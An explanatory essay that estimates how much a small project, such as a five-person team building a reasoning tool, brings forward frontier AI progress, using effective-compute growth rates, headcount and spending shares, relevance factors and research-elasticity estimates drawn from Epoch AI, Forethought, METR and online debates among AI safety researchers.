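# Estimating how much a small contribution speeds up AI progress

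## What does it mean for one piece of work to speed up AI?

The amount by which a piece of work speeds up AI progress is how much earlier AI reaches a given level of ability than it would have if that work had never existed. The work might be a research paper, a software tool, or a year of one engineer's time. For most projects, the speedup is days or hours. People try to estimate it because many of those who build AI tools worry about what more advanced AI will do and would rather not bring it closer.

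Suppose a team of five wants to spend a year building an AI tool that helps people reason, perhaps by checking the steps of an argument or producing forecasts. Suppose also that 5,000 people already work on advancing the most capable systems. A colleague tells the team that their tool will hasten dangerous AI. How much sooner would dangerous AI arrive because of the tool?

Forethought, a research organisation, recommends building tools of this kind in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), and addresses the colleague's objection in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). Some applications, such as software for automated negotiation, are peripheral to AI research. They could bring advanced AI forward by adding to excitement and therefore investment, or delay it by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small. It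 is more concerned about tools that automate research, since automating one field may help to automate another. But it doesn't estimate the size of the effect in either case, and the team needs an estimate because a difference of an hour would probably be small enough to answer the colleague's objection, while a month might not be.

In estimates of how much a project speeds up AI, the frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given date, together with the research that advances them. The counterfactual is how the field would have progressed if the team had not done the project. Nobody observes the counterfactual, so every figure for a speed-up depends on a model of it.

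### Level, rate and arrival

"This accelerates AI" can mean that the best systems on a given date are better than they would have been without the work, that the field is improving faster, or that a fixed level of capability arrives earlier. Estimates in days use the third meaning, because it is the only one measured in units of time.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a clear example of a change in rate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. We can't work out from this change in rate alone how many days earlier a particular system appeared.

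A one-off improvement raises the level of AI progress but not its rate, so progress stays slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been, by a constant amount. A higher rate widens the gap for as long as it lasts. If the field runs 1% faster for one year and then returns to its old pace, it ends the year 3.65 days ahead and, on the simplest assumptions, stays there. If it runs 1% faster forever, no single number of days describes the speed-up, because the lead keeps growing. A level that was one year away arrives less than four days early, and a level that was ten years away arrives about 36 days early.

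The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar distinction for the whole of human history, but uses "speed-up" differently. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord uses "advancement" to mean reaching each point in development earlier, and "speed-up" to mean a lasting change of pace. A three-day speed-up, in the sense used for AI projects, is therefore a three-day advancement in Ord's terms. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* gives an example of a change of pace producing an advancement, in which a burst of faster progress brings everything forward by a year.

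### Turning a gain into days

Much of the improvement in AI comes from using more computation for training. The rest comes from algorithmic progress, which means better methods, and usually also better training data, that get the same result with less computation. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project now beats GPT-2's score for about $73 (Willison, 2026). Cheaper hardware explains part of that drop, and better methods and data explain much of the rest.

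Effective compute combines the two sources by multiplying physical computation by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so a developer who doubles both has four times as much effective compute. Anson Ho explains the idea in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) by asking how much more computation the old methods would have needed to match the new result.

Suppose that effective compute at the frontier grows exponentially, and that a given level of capability needs a given amount of it. Now every frontier developer adopts an improvement that multiplies efficiency by some factor, 1.01 for a gain of 1%. From then on the field has, at each moment, what it would otherwise have had slightly later. How much later is simply the time that ordinary growth would have taken to supply the same factor:

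speed-up (in years) = ln(gain) / growth rate

Here ln is the natural logarithm, the gain is the factor 1.01, and the growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the growth rate is ln 3, or about 1.10. Dividing ln 1.01, which is 0.00995, by this growth rate gives 0.0091 years, or 3.3 days.

The 1% gain is worth 3.3 days of algorithmic progress. It would bring a threshold forward by the same 3.3 days only if the supply of computation stayed constant, but developers are also buying more chips. If physical computation grows fourfold a year while efficiency triples, effective compute grows twelvefold, which is a growth rate of ln 12, or 2.48. The same 1% then brings the threshold forward by only about 1.5 days.

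The time saved does not depend on how far away the threshold is. If growth is steady and the gain lasts, a level two years away and a level ten years away both come 1.5 days sooner, though early gains often do not last. If growth is not steady, the time saved depends on the growth rate when the field reaches the threshold, and a 1% head start saves fewer days when that rate is higher.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. Interviews with two prolific contributors implied that each further 1% gain took about 16 hours of labour, or $2,400. If such gains transferred fully to frontier models, one person could bring everybody's AI forward by more than a day with two days' work, and a field of thousands would progress far faster than it does. So most of these gains must either fail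 to transfer or duplicate what the large developers already have. Some do transfer, such as Muon, a method for adjusting a network's weights during training, which began in the speedrun and is now widely used. But the calculation above depends mostly on the assumption that every frontier developer adopts the improvement.

### How fast the frontier is moving

The growth of training compute is better known than the growth of efficiency. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Company spending offers only a rough check, because it covers running models as well as training them. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Each dollar spent on chips also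 buys about 49% more performance every year, so the computation these companies can buy is growing between 4.5-fold and sixfold a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year instead of fourfold, and efficiency still triples, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and the 1% gain is worth 1.3 days instead of 1.5.

Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives the familiar figure of threefold a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) gets about the same figure from the falling prices of running models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware and competition. Estimates for leading models tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of about ninefold a year, with a range of threefold to fortyfold. Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold, though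 Ho warns that this guess could change from one day to the next. At the low end, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds only about 1.6-fold when data and model size stay fixed.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a still higher estimate of sixtyfold per year. This is how fast the computation needed to match an existing level of capability falls once somebody has reached it. That matters a good deal for who can copy a dangerous system, but it is the wrong rate for estimating when a new level will first be reached.

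| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Where the rate comes from | A 1% gain in days of algorithmic progress | Speed-up in days, with compute growing fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| 3× | *The Price of Progress*; Epoch AI | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 10× | Ho's best guess | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 50× | Top of Ho's range | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The yearly rates in the table differ by a factor of about thirty, but the speed-ups differ by a factor of less than three. Taking the logarithm narrows the gap, and the growth of physical computation, which is the same in every row, narrows it further. The uncertainty about the yearly rate therefore matters fairly little for this purpose, and "about a day" is a reasonable working value for a 1% gain across the frontier.

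A smooth growth rate hides how uneven the progress has been. In the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer that underlies today's language models accounted for 72% of the measured efficiency gains on a logarithmic scale. The benefit also depended on scale. A decade of progress is 22,000-fold by another estimate, but might be only twentyfold for very small training runs. A percentage that a team measures on a small model may therefore be wrong for a large one. The kind of work matters too. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, and attributed a 12-fold efficiency gain to data and a 3.7-fold gain to the models themselves.

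The long-run trend may also be out of date. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the continuing acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence its assessors found most informative. But if the whole frontier moved at twice the fifteenfold trend on a log scale, a 1% gain would be worth about 16 hours of progress instead of 1.3 days.

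Some measures of capability already rise in roughly a straight line, so one can divide the gain by the yearly rise without taking a logarithm. LessWrong user dprkay did this in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) with METR's data on Anthropic's models. At 29 index points a year, a gap of 1.6 to 1.7 points is about three weeks of progress. If the index rose half as fast, the same gap would be about six weeks.

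The choice of measure can matter more than any of this. One possible fixed measure is pretraining loss, which scores how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss on a fixed set of its own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year since then. An improvement of 0.001 equals nearly 17 days of progress at the old rate and a little over two at the new one. Which rate to use depends on why the rate changed. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suspects that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. If so, the faster decline will end, and its rate is a poor guide to when AI will reach a threshold several years away.

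Loss also leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A large improvement to that stage would count as no speed-up when measured by loss, even though anyone using the models would notice it at once. An estimate of how many days sooner AI reaches "a fixed level of capability" is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the capability.

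### From a year of work to a number of days

The estimate for the team of five starts with a year of their labour, not with a 1% gain. That is a thousandth of what 5,000 people do in a year, and a thousandth of a year is just under nine hours. Several factors then scale that figure. The relevance factor is how much an hour spent on the reasoning tool advances the frontier, relative to an average hour spent trying to advance it. The overall elasticity is the percentage rise in the rate of AI progress from a 1% rise in research labour, and it is below one if extra researchers add less than proportionally. Persistence is the fraction of the initial speed-up that remains when AI reaches the level of interest. The replaceability discount removes the part of the effect that others would have produced anyway, then or later. With an elasticity below one, nine hours is closer to an upper limit than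 to a forecast, unless an hour on the tool advances the frontier more than an average hour spent trying to advance it.

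## What share of the field's effort is one project?

The simplest way to estimate a speed-up is to divide a project's labour by the field's. Suppose N people work on advancing the frontier and all contribute equally. In a year, one person produces 1/N of the year's progress. The whole field needs 1/N of a year to produce that much, so that is how far ahead one person's work puts it:

speed-up (in days) = 365 × person-years of work / N

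With 5,000 people in the field, one person-year equals 0.073 days of the field's work, or about 105 minutes, and the team's five person-years equal 8.8 hours. One person working for five years gives the same result as five people working for one, as long as the field stays the same size. If 10,000 people were already working in the field, the same project would equal 4.4 hours of its work.

That division depends on assuming that an hour spent inventing a new training method counts the same as an hour spent maintaining test software. We also assume that twice as many people make twice as much progress, though in practice extra researchers probably add less than that, and that people are the only input, so the number of chips doesn't matter. The team's work must be aimed at the frontier and reach every frontier developer, as a published method might but a trade secret would not, and the lead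 it creates must never shrink. We assume too that nobody else would have done the same work, and that the five team members would otherwise have done something with no bearing on AI. If they would otherwise have been frontier researchers, the project takes five people away from the frontier and may slow it down. Finally, the count of people in the field has to be correct.

Most of these assumptions make the 8.8-hour estimate too high. Only the assumption of equal productivity could make it far too low, and people have argued about that assumption for years.

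### "A small part of that effort"

Paul Christiano gave an early statement of the argument in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session from spring 2021. Christiano works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and had recently left OpenAI, where he managed the alignment team. Somebody asked him to imagine that his research had proved bad for the world a hundred years later, and to explain what had happened. One of his answers was that alignment work might significantly hasten dangerous AI. Developers might need alignment techniques to build any system with a big impact, or the techniques might encourage development by making developers expect to benefit from it.

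Christiano did not think this very likely to matter. He thought people who worry about such side effects often make a huge quantitative error, because changing the world a lot usually takes a lot of deliberate effort. Daniel Filan objected that AI research itself seemed like something well-meaning people might do, yet it had a serious chance of being very bad for the world. Christiano replied that even if he worked full time on pushing the field forward, "I'd be a small part of that effort", and he wasn't trying to push it forward. He made up a much larger fraction of the work that he would be sad to lose if the field went faster. He gave no figure, and he said he would feel differently if alignment work were not really helping.

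This is the share-of-effort method without the division. It assumes that a person can't achieve more by accident than they could on purpose.

Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, replied to Christiano that the ceiling might be much higher than a headcount implies. She argued that if people in AI safety are broadly right, they understand important features of AI development that the rest of the field has surprisingly wrong. A few people who know where the technology is going could then contribute as much as a much larger part of the field. Barnes still agreed with Christiano's overall point, but thought he sometimes overestimated how obvious things were to other machine-learning researchers.

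This objection is easy to put into the formula, but it is hard to know what number to use. If each member of the team of five counts for fifty average researchers, the 8.8 hours become 18 days. Christiano's guesses in the same session allow for very unequal contributions. He thought that about half of the remaining improvement needed for human-level AI would come from software, and that this half might be five to ten times as large as the gain from ReLUs, a simple change to what each artificial neuron computes that made deep networks easier to train. He called the numbers made up, but if they are right, one new idea as good as ReLUs would supply between a tenth and a fifth of all the remaining software progress, far more than dividing by headcount would suggest.

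### Moving every safety researcher to the frontier

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, put numbers on the argument in 2024. Tamsin Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, had urged people worried about AI to keep nearly all their research private, partly because far more people are trying to build powerful AI than to make it safe, and they have far more resources. Greenblatt drew the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance. More than ten times as many people, in his estimate, work directly on making AI more capable as on making it safer. Suppose that both groups are equally able. Then moving every safety researcher to full-time work on capabilities would add less than 10% to the effort. (He was comparing this with how much safety research would slow down if nobody published it.)

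A year of such a wholesale switch would bring the frontier forward by at most about 36 days. If there were 500 safety researchers and 5,000 capabilities researchers, each of the 500 would account for 105 minutes, as before. Greenblatt's version therefore has the same weak point as Christiano's, the assumption of equal ability, which Greenblatt himself calls a simplification.

Others in the discussion challenged that assumption directly. One commenter cited reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers developed it, and OpenAI used it to turn erratic text predictors into a useful product. The example is awkward for the headcount argument because Christiano had named his part in making RLHF practical as one of the two pieces of work he was most proud of. The response expressed doubt about the example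 but conceded that safety researchers could speed up AI progress substantially if their work does more for capability and profit than research aimed directly at those goals, and if nobody else would have produced it. Another commenter disliked this style of reasoning because reducing the situation to a ratio can throw away information that people already have.

There is also a decent case against giving insight so much weight. Several researchers who replied to Leake argued that ideas are easy to come up with and that the value lies in knowing which ones work. Finding out takes experiments, which make up most of capabilities research, and developers tend to ignore ideas presented without them. The history of deep learning also includes many clever ideas that led nowhere, and some successful ones whose inventors were wrong about why they worked. On this account, being right about the general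 direction of AI is worth something, but a team of five still has to do the same kind of testing as everyone else.

I would expect the weight to depend on how unusual the insight is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing about human-level AI in 2008, when few people took the idea seriously, so he accounted for a much larger share of the discussion than anyone could today.

### Does founding a company count?

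Later critics argued that the headcount left out the most important contribution, which was helping to found AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic account for a huge proportion of AI progress over the past decade, and both have had close ties to the AI safety community from the start. If helping to create these companies counts as capabilities work, then a small community did a very significant fraction of that work, and any estimate that omits it will be badly wrong.

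The reply to these critics accepted much of the history, including that safety researchers helped create the companies because they were a large part of the few who took human-level AI seriously, though a small part of the field. It also accepted that Barnes's comment looked right in hindsight. But it argued that the companies and many ordinary machine-learning researchers are now familiar with the idea of human-level AI, so a newcomer who hears about it from a friend adds much less than a newcomer did in 2015.

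The critics replied that many researchers talk about human-level AI only because it has become respectable, and still don't take seriously the possibility that AI will improve itself. People who think for themselves about what comes next can still lay out a path that others follow. Anthropic's staff took such ideas more seriously than their rivals did, and the critics thought this helped the company catch up from far behind.

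Part of this disagreement is about how to divide credit. Suppose ten people spend four years founding and running a company that raises the field's total effort by 5% over that time. The frontier ends up 0.2 years, or 73 days, ahead. Forty person-years of ordinary work in a field of 5,000 people would advance it by just under three days. Both figures can be right, but if the founders get credit for all 73 days, the company's staff can't also get credit for their shares of the work, because the total would exceed 73 days. The 5% must also be net of the frontier work that many of the staff would have done elsewhere.

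A share of effort is therefore a poor guide to the effect of changing the field's size. For the team of five, this matters only if their tool attracts people or money that would otherwise have stayed out of frontier AI.

### Who is in the field?

The figure of 5,000 is a round number and depends heavily on how the field is defined. The largest headcount would include everyone who publishes on machine learning. If that were 100,000 people, the team's year of work would speed up AI progress by 26 minutes. But one of the researchers who answered Leake thought that most papers in the area make no real progress and so don't affect how fast AI advances. If so, including their authors in the headcount makes any project's speedup look too small to matter.

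Counting only research staff at the leading companies avoids this, but outsiders can't do it accurately. OpenAI and Anthropic report their staff numbers only sporadically, so Epoch AI has to estimate even the current totals. Those totals also include many people who do no research. Epoch AI found that sales and related work was the largest category in both companies' 2026 job postings. Research jobs fell from 23% of OpenAI's hiring in 2021 to 4.4% in 2024, according to *全网吹爆Noam加盟，但OpenAI的亏损账单又厚了一页* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体. These figures are for hiring, and a company that hires few researchers in one year may still employ many.

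Comparing companies is also hard. For Google, Epoch AI counts the staff of the main AI division, which may leave out the kind of support workers included in OpenAI's total. Companies also differ in what they outsource. Counting only employees leaves out contractors who produce training data, even though better data seems to explain much of the recent gain in efficiency. If the core of the field were only 1,000 people, a year of the team's work would be worth 1.8 days.

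Spending has the advantage of covering people and chips in one unit. 钛媒体 puts OpenAI's research and development costs for 2025 at $19.18 billion, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft for computation. If the team of five costs $1.5 million a year, its share of OpenAI's research budget is worth 41 minutes, and including other developers' spending would shrink it further. The team's share is worth about an hour and a half when measured against the $8.59 billion that did not go to Microsoft. The comparison goes out of date quickly, because developers' spending on computation is growing so fast that a team with a flat budget becomes a much smaller part of the total every year.

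Economic theory offers a case for using spending to measure shares of effort. If doubling every input doubles output, and each input earns what an extra unit of it adds, then an input's share of spending equals its share of the output. AI salaries don't fit this theory very well. OpenAI's UK arm spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff in 2025, or about £2.3 million each, mostly in salaries and share awards (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Measured by spending, somebody who costs a non-profit £230,000 would count as a tenth of one of these people. The gap may partly reflect skill, but it also reflects competition for staff and the value of OpenAI's shares, and some able people accept low pay because they care about the work.

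A project's share of the field's effort is smallest when measured by computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. A team that runs eight H100s all year has one part in 500,000 of that 4 million, and the same fraction of a year is about a minute.

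However, much of this computation serves customers. Even Epoch AI's 2026 estimates, which cover five developers, combine research and training with inference, which means running finished models. According to its accounts, OpenAI spent $7.5 billion on inference in 2025 and paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research computation, which gives a rough idea of the split. If all three companies divided their chips in that proportion, the team's share of the research part would still amount to less than two minutes.

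| How to measure the field | Size of the field | The team's part | Share of a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who publishes on machine learning | 100,000 people (illustrative) | 5 people | 26 minutes |
| People advancing the frontier | 5,000 people (running example) | 5 people | 8.8 hours |
| A narrow core of researchers | 1,000 people (illustrative) | 5 people | 1.8 days |
| OpenAI's research spending in 2025 | $19.18 billion (钛媒体) | $1.5 million | 41 minutes |
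| Chips at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 4 million H100-equivalents (Epoch AI) | 8 chips | 1 minute |

The largest answer in the table is about 2,500 times the smallest. That range overstates the real uncertainty, because some of these measures suit the team badly. The five team members contribute mostly thought and code, so comparing their eight chips with a frontier developer's millions leaves out nearly everything they do. A headcount of people doing similar work suits them better and gives an answer between several hours and a couple of days. The chip count would be the natural choice for a project that mainly used computation.

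### When AI systems do the research

A headcount measures a project's share of the field's effort only while people do the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

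One way to repair the formula is to count the work each person does with AI's help. If agents triple the output of everyone in the field, including the team, then the team's output and the field's output both triple, and the answer is still 8.8 hours. The answer changes when access is unequal. Suppose agents let a frontier researcher do the work of three people, while the weaker models sold to the public let a member of the team do the work of two. The team now supplies ten units of labour out of 15,000, and the answer falls to 5.8 hours.

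Nobody knows what these multipliers are. OpenAI reports that its researchers are contributing code faster and running more experiments, but it expects overall progress to grow less because research has many other bottlenecks. An estimate of the field's effort would therefore be too high if it counted lines of code and too low if it counted only people.

If agents came to do most of the work, headcount would be a poor measure of the field's size, because a company could expand its research by running more agents without hiring anybody. Computation would become a much better measure of labour than it is now. Suppose 5,000 people worked alongside agents that did the work of another 45,000. Five people without agents would then be worth 53 minutes, but five who decided what thousands of agents worked on might be worth far more than 8.8 hours. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities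 and judge which results to pursue.

### Work that is not aimed at the frontier

The team of five is building a reasoning tool, and so far the calculation has treated an hour on the tool as an hour of frontier research. Multiplying by the relevance factor, r, removes that assumption:

speed-up (in days) = 365 × r × person-years of work / N

If an hour on the tool does a tenth as much for the frontier as an hour of ordinary frontier research, r is 0.1 and the 8.8 hours become 53 minutes. If r is 0.01, they become about five minutes. An r above one means the project does more for the frontier than ordinary frontier research would. Christiano and Greenblatt both reasoned as though r could not exceed one for safety research, but the commenter who brought up RLHF thought it sometimes does.

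A project's label is a weak guide to its relevance factor. Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, has come to doubt that there is a clear line between alignment research and capabilities research. Even measuring AI may help advance it. METR does not build AI systems, but one participant in the dispute over founding companies thought Barnes was underestimating how much METR contributes to acceleration.

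For a tool, the more useful questions are who will use it and how much time it will save them. Suppose the five work 1,800 hours each, or 9,000 hours in total. If the finished tool saves each of the 5,000 people at the frontier one hour over a year, it saves 5,000 hours of frontier research. The relevance factor is then 5,000 divided by 9,000, or 0.56, and the speed-up is 4.9 hours. The factor reaches one when the tool saves each researcher 1.8 hours a year, or about two minutes a week. If the tool saves each researcher ten minutes a week for fifty weeks, the factor is 4.6 and the speed-up is 1.7 days, before counting any use in later years.

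So a tool can easily have a relevance factor above one if frontier researchers adopt it widely. But the time it saves must be measured against what they would otherwise use, and researchers at the leading companies already have strong agents of their own. If they never use a forecasting tool, its relevance factor depends on whether its methods, or the interest it attracts, affect frontier research some other way.

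## How much does progress respond to extra research effort?

Dividing a project's labour by the field's assumes that 1% more researchers make progress 1% faster. In 2023 Christiano guessed that 10% more capabilities researchers would speed up progress by perhaps only 3%, because of crowding among researchers and the importance of computation. He was arguing online against the view that safety researchers should avoid work that also makes AI more capable, and he called this a rough argument that shouldn't replace looking at the facts of a particular case.

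The guess implies an overall elasticity, e, of about 0.3, so 1% more research labour raises the rate of total AI progress by about 0.3%. The team of five adds 0.1% to the field's labour for a year, which would speed up progress by 8.8 hours if progress rose in proportion to labour. With this elasticity, the speedup is about 2.6 hours.

Christiano also guessed that if safety researchers made up 10% of all researchers and ignored the side effects of their work, they would speed up progress by less than 1%. Adding ten safety researchers to every ninety others increases labour by 11%. On his figures, that much extra labour would speed up progress by a little over 3% if it went into ordinary capabilities research. His guess therefore implies a relevance factor below about 0.3 for safety work. If the same were true of the team's reasoning tool, it would bring AI forward by less than 50 minutes.

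Christiano offered no data for either guess. Economists and forecasters have since tried to measure how much AI progress responds to research effort, mostly because they want to know what happens when AI systems do the research themselves.

### Why extra researchers add less than their share

Some of the work extra researchers do duplicates what others are doing. If two groups find the same improvement in the same month, the second discovery adds nothing, and this happens more often as a field gets crowded.

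Researchers also need chips to test new ideas about training. If the number of chips stays the same, 1% more researchers means about 1% fewer chips for each. They can wait their turn or run smaller experiments, but the results of small experiments don't always carry over to large models.

Ideas also get harder to find, because a field can make each discovery only once. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data. An extra researcher can still be useful today, but later discoveries become harder for everyone, which affects how long an early gain lasts.

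### The idea-production function

The economist Charles Jones combined these effects in an equation in 1995, to describe productivity growth in whole economies. For AI it is usually written like this:

growth of A = c · L^λ · A^(−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, and the left-hand side is its proportional growth rate, which is 1.10 a year when efficiency triples annually. L is the amount of research labour. The constant c covers everything else that affects the rate, including the chips available for experiments. The exponent λ is the research elasticity, which measures how much faster efficiency grows now if more people work on it. The exponent β determines how quickly further improvements get harder as efficiency rises.

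Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives median values of 0.3 for λ and 0.25 for β. With these values, 1% more researchers make algorithmic progress 0.3% faster, and doubling the number of researchers makes it only 23% faster. If efficiency doubled and the number of researchers stayed the same, progress would slow by 16%.

The symbols vary between papers. Many authors use λ for duplication alone and deal with computation separately. Forethought multiplies 0.6 for duplication by 0.5 for labour's part in research alongside computation, and calls the product (0.3) p. This product is the research elasticity, because it gives the full effect of adding people without adding chips.

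The equation also treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that it implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. An estimate of λ therefore describes the effect of adding average researchers, so Barnes's objection to headcounts applies to it too.

Most published work estimates neither exponent by itself. It estimates their ratio, r = λ/β, which has no connection with the relevance factor. The ratio matters if AI systems take over the research. On a fixed number of chips, doubling efficiency lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A and the equation becomes:

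growth of A = c · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, r is above one and each gain makes the next come faster, so progress accelerates without any more people or chips. If r is below one, progress slows down. Whether r is above one matters a great deal for the world, but the team wants to know how much a few extra people speed up progress now, which depends on λ.

### Why an estimate of r does not give λ

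Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research labour. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate while labour has also been growing, the extra labour must have just made up for the increasing difficulty. So λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, and rearranging shows that the ratio of the growth rates is λ/β, which is r.

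*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this calculation with algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripling every year, which gives an r of about 1. But these trends fit equally well whether λ and β are both 0.3 or both 0.9. The team's effect would be three times as large in the second case, and no amount of data on two steady trends can show which case is correct.

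*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a study from Epoch AI, shows how bad this problem gets with real data. It uses yearly figures for US productivity and the number of US researchers from 1948 to 2014. The two series rise together so closely that the 66 observations are about as useful as three would be for estimating the exponents separately. The study's best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, and it could not rule out zero, which would mean that researchers made no difference. If λ is above zero, though, the same data give a fairly precise estimate of r, about 0.25.

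For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues had little more than an average rate of improvement over ten years and a count of people publishing in the field. They estimated r at about 1.4, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4. The interval for λ ran from 0.3 to 6. At λ = 6, 1% more researchers would make progress about 6% faster, which is hard to believe, but the data don't rule it out.

Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program, where effort and efficiency did not rise together. With 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024, they estimated λ at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08, and β at 0.48. Dividing the growth rates would have given an r of 2.4, almost three times the 0.83 from the full analysis. The λ estimate is probably the best direct one for any kind of software, but they measured effort by the number of tests the project ran each day, and tests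 use computing power. So the 0.39 partly reflects the effect of running more experiments, and adding only people might achieve less.

| Field | Source | r | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess software | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | 0.3 to 6 |
| AI software in general | Forethought | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | 0.3 (0.15 to 0.6) |
| AI, efficiency of running models | Tadepalli | 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) | no separate estimate |
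| AI, efficiency of training | Cunningham and colleagues | about 1 | no separate estimate |

Forethought set separate ranges for λ and r and drew values from each independently in its simulations. Its median for r started from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. Forethought doubled this because more efficient training also produces more capable models, then raised it to 4 to allow for improvements made after the first stage of training. It then cut the figure to 3 because its scenario has no growth in the computing power available for experiments, to 1.7 because researchers would lose the easy gains that come with each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns will probably worsen over time. The range runs from a third of this median to three times it. Each adjustment is reasonable, but after five of them the final number depends more on judgement than on the original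 data.

The estimates of r differ partly because they use different measures of progress and effort. Tadepalli measures progress by the fall in computation needed to run a model at a given standard, while Cunningham and colleagues use the fall in computation needed to train one. Counting only the staff of leading companies gives much faster growth in labour, and so a lower r, than counting everyone publishing in a field that was already large. The amount of computation was also growing throughout, so a study that counts only people credits them with some of the progress that came from extra computation.

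Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI research could accelerate itself, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. Knowing the rate would help the team much less, because it would narrow the range for r but leave λ almost as uncertain.

### How much does scarce computation hold research back?

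Another approach is to ask AI researchers. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which would provide 900 times as much labour. The researchers thought AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster, and most said the main constraint would be the time needed to run experiments. One said that researchers already had to wait for chips to run experiments.

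They saw ways around the constraint. Small experiments take more time to code than to run, so extra labour would help with those, and more careful work could avoid badly designed experiments and subtle bugs. But one researcher warned that some methods only work at scale. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

The geometric mean of the answers was that progress would be five times as fast. Dividing ln 5 by ln 900 gives an elasticity of 0.24, and the lowest and highest answers give 0.10 and 0.44. These are overall elasticities, since the question was about all AI progress. The answers came from only five people, whom the interviewers found through their own professional networks, and the question was about a change far larger than five extra researchers.

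The response depends on how much labour is added, because computation becomes a tighter bottleneck as labour grows. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* illustrates this with a standard formula in which research needs both labour and computation, and neither fully replaces the other. With Davidson's example values and a fixed number of chips, unlimited labour would make software progress at most 32 times faster, and 900 times the labour would make it about 10 times faster. The average elasticity over that 900-fold increase is 0.34, but the first 1% of extra labour speeds up progress by 0.5%, an elasticity of 0.5. The interviews may therefore understate the effect of a small addition.

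The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asked the reverse question in interviews for its scenario *AI 2027*. According to Forethought, researchers said they would progress about 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computation. This implies an elasticity to computation of only 0.22. If doubling both inputs would double research output, labour's elasticity is 0.78, or 0.47 after Forethought's allowance for duplication. So researchers' guesses about their own work can support quite different values of λ.

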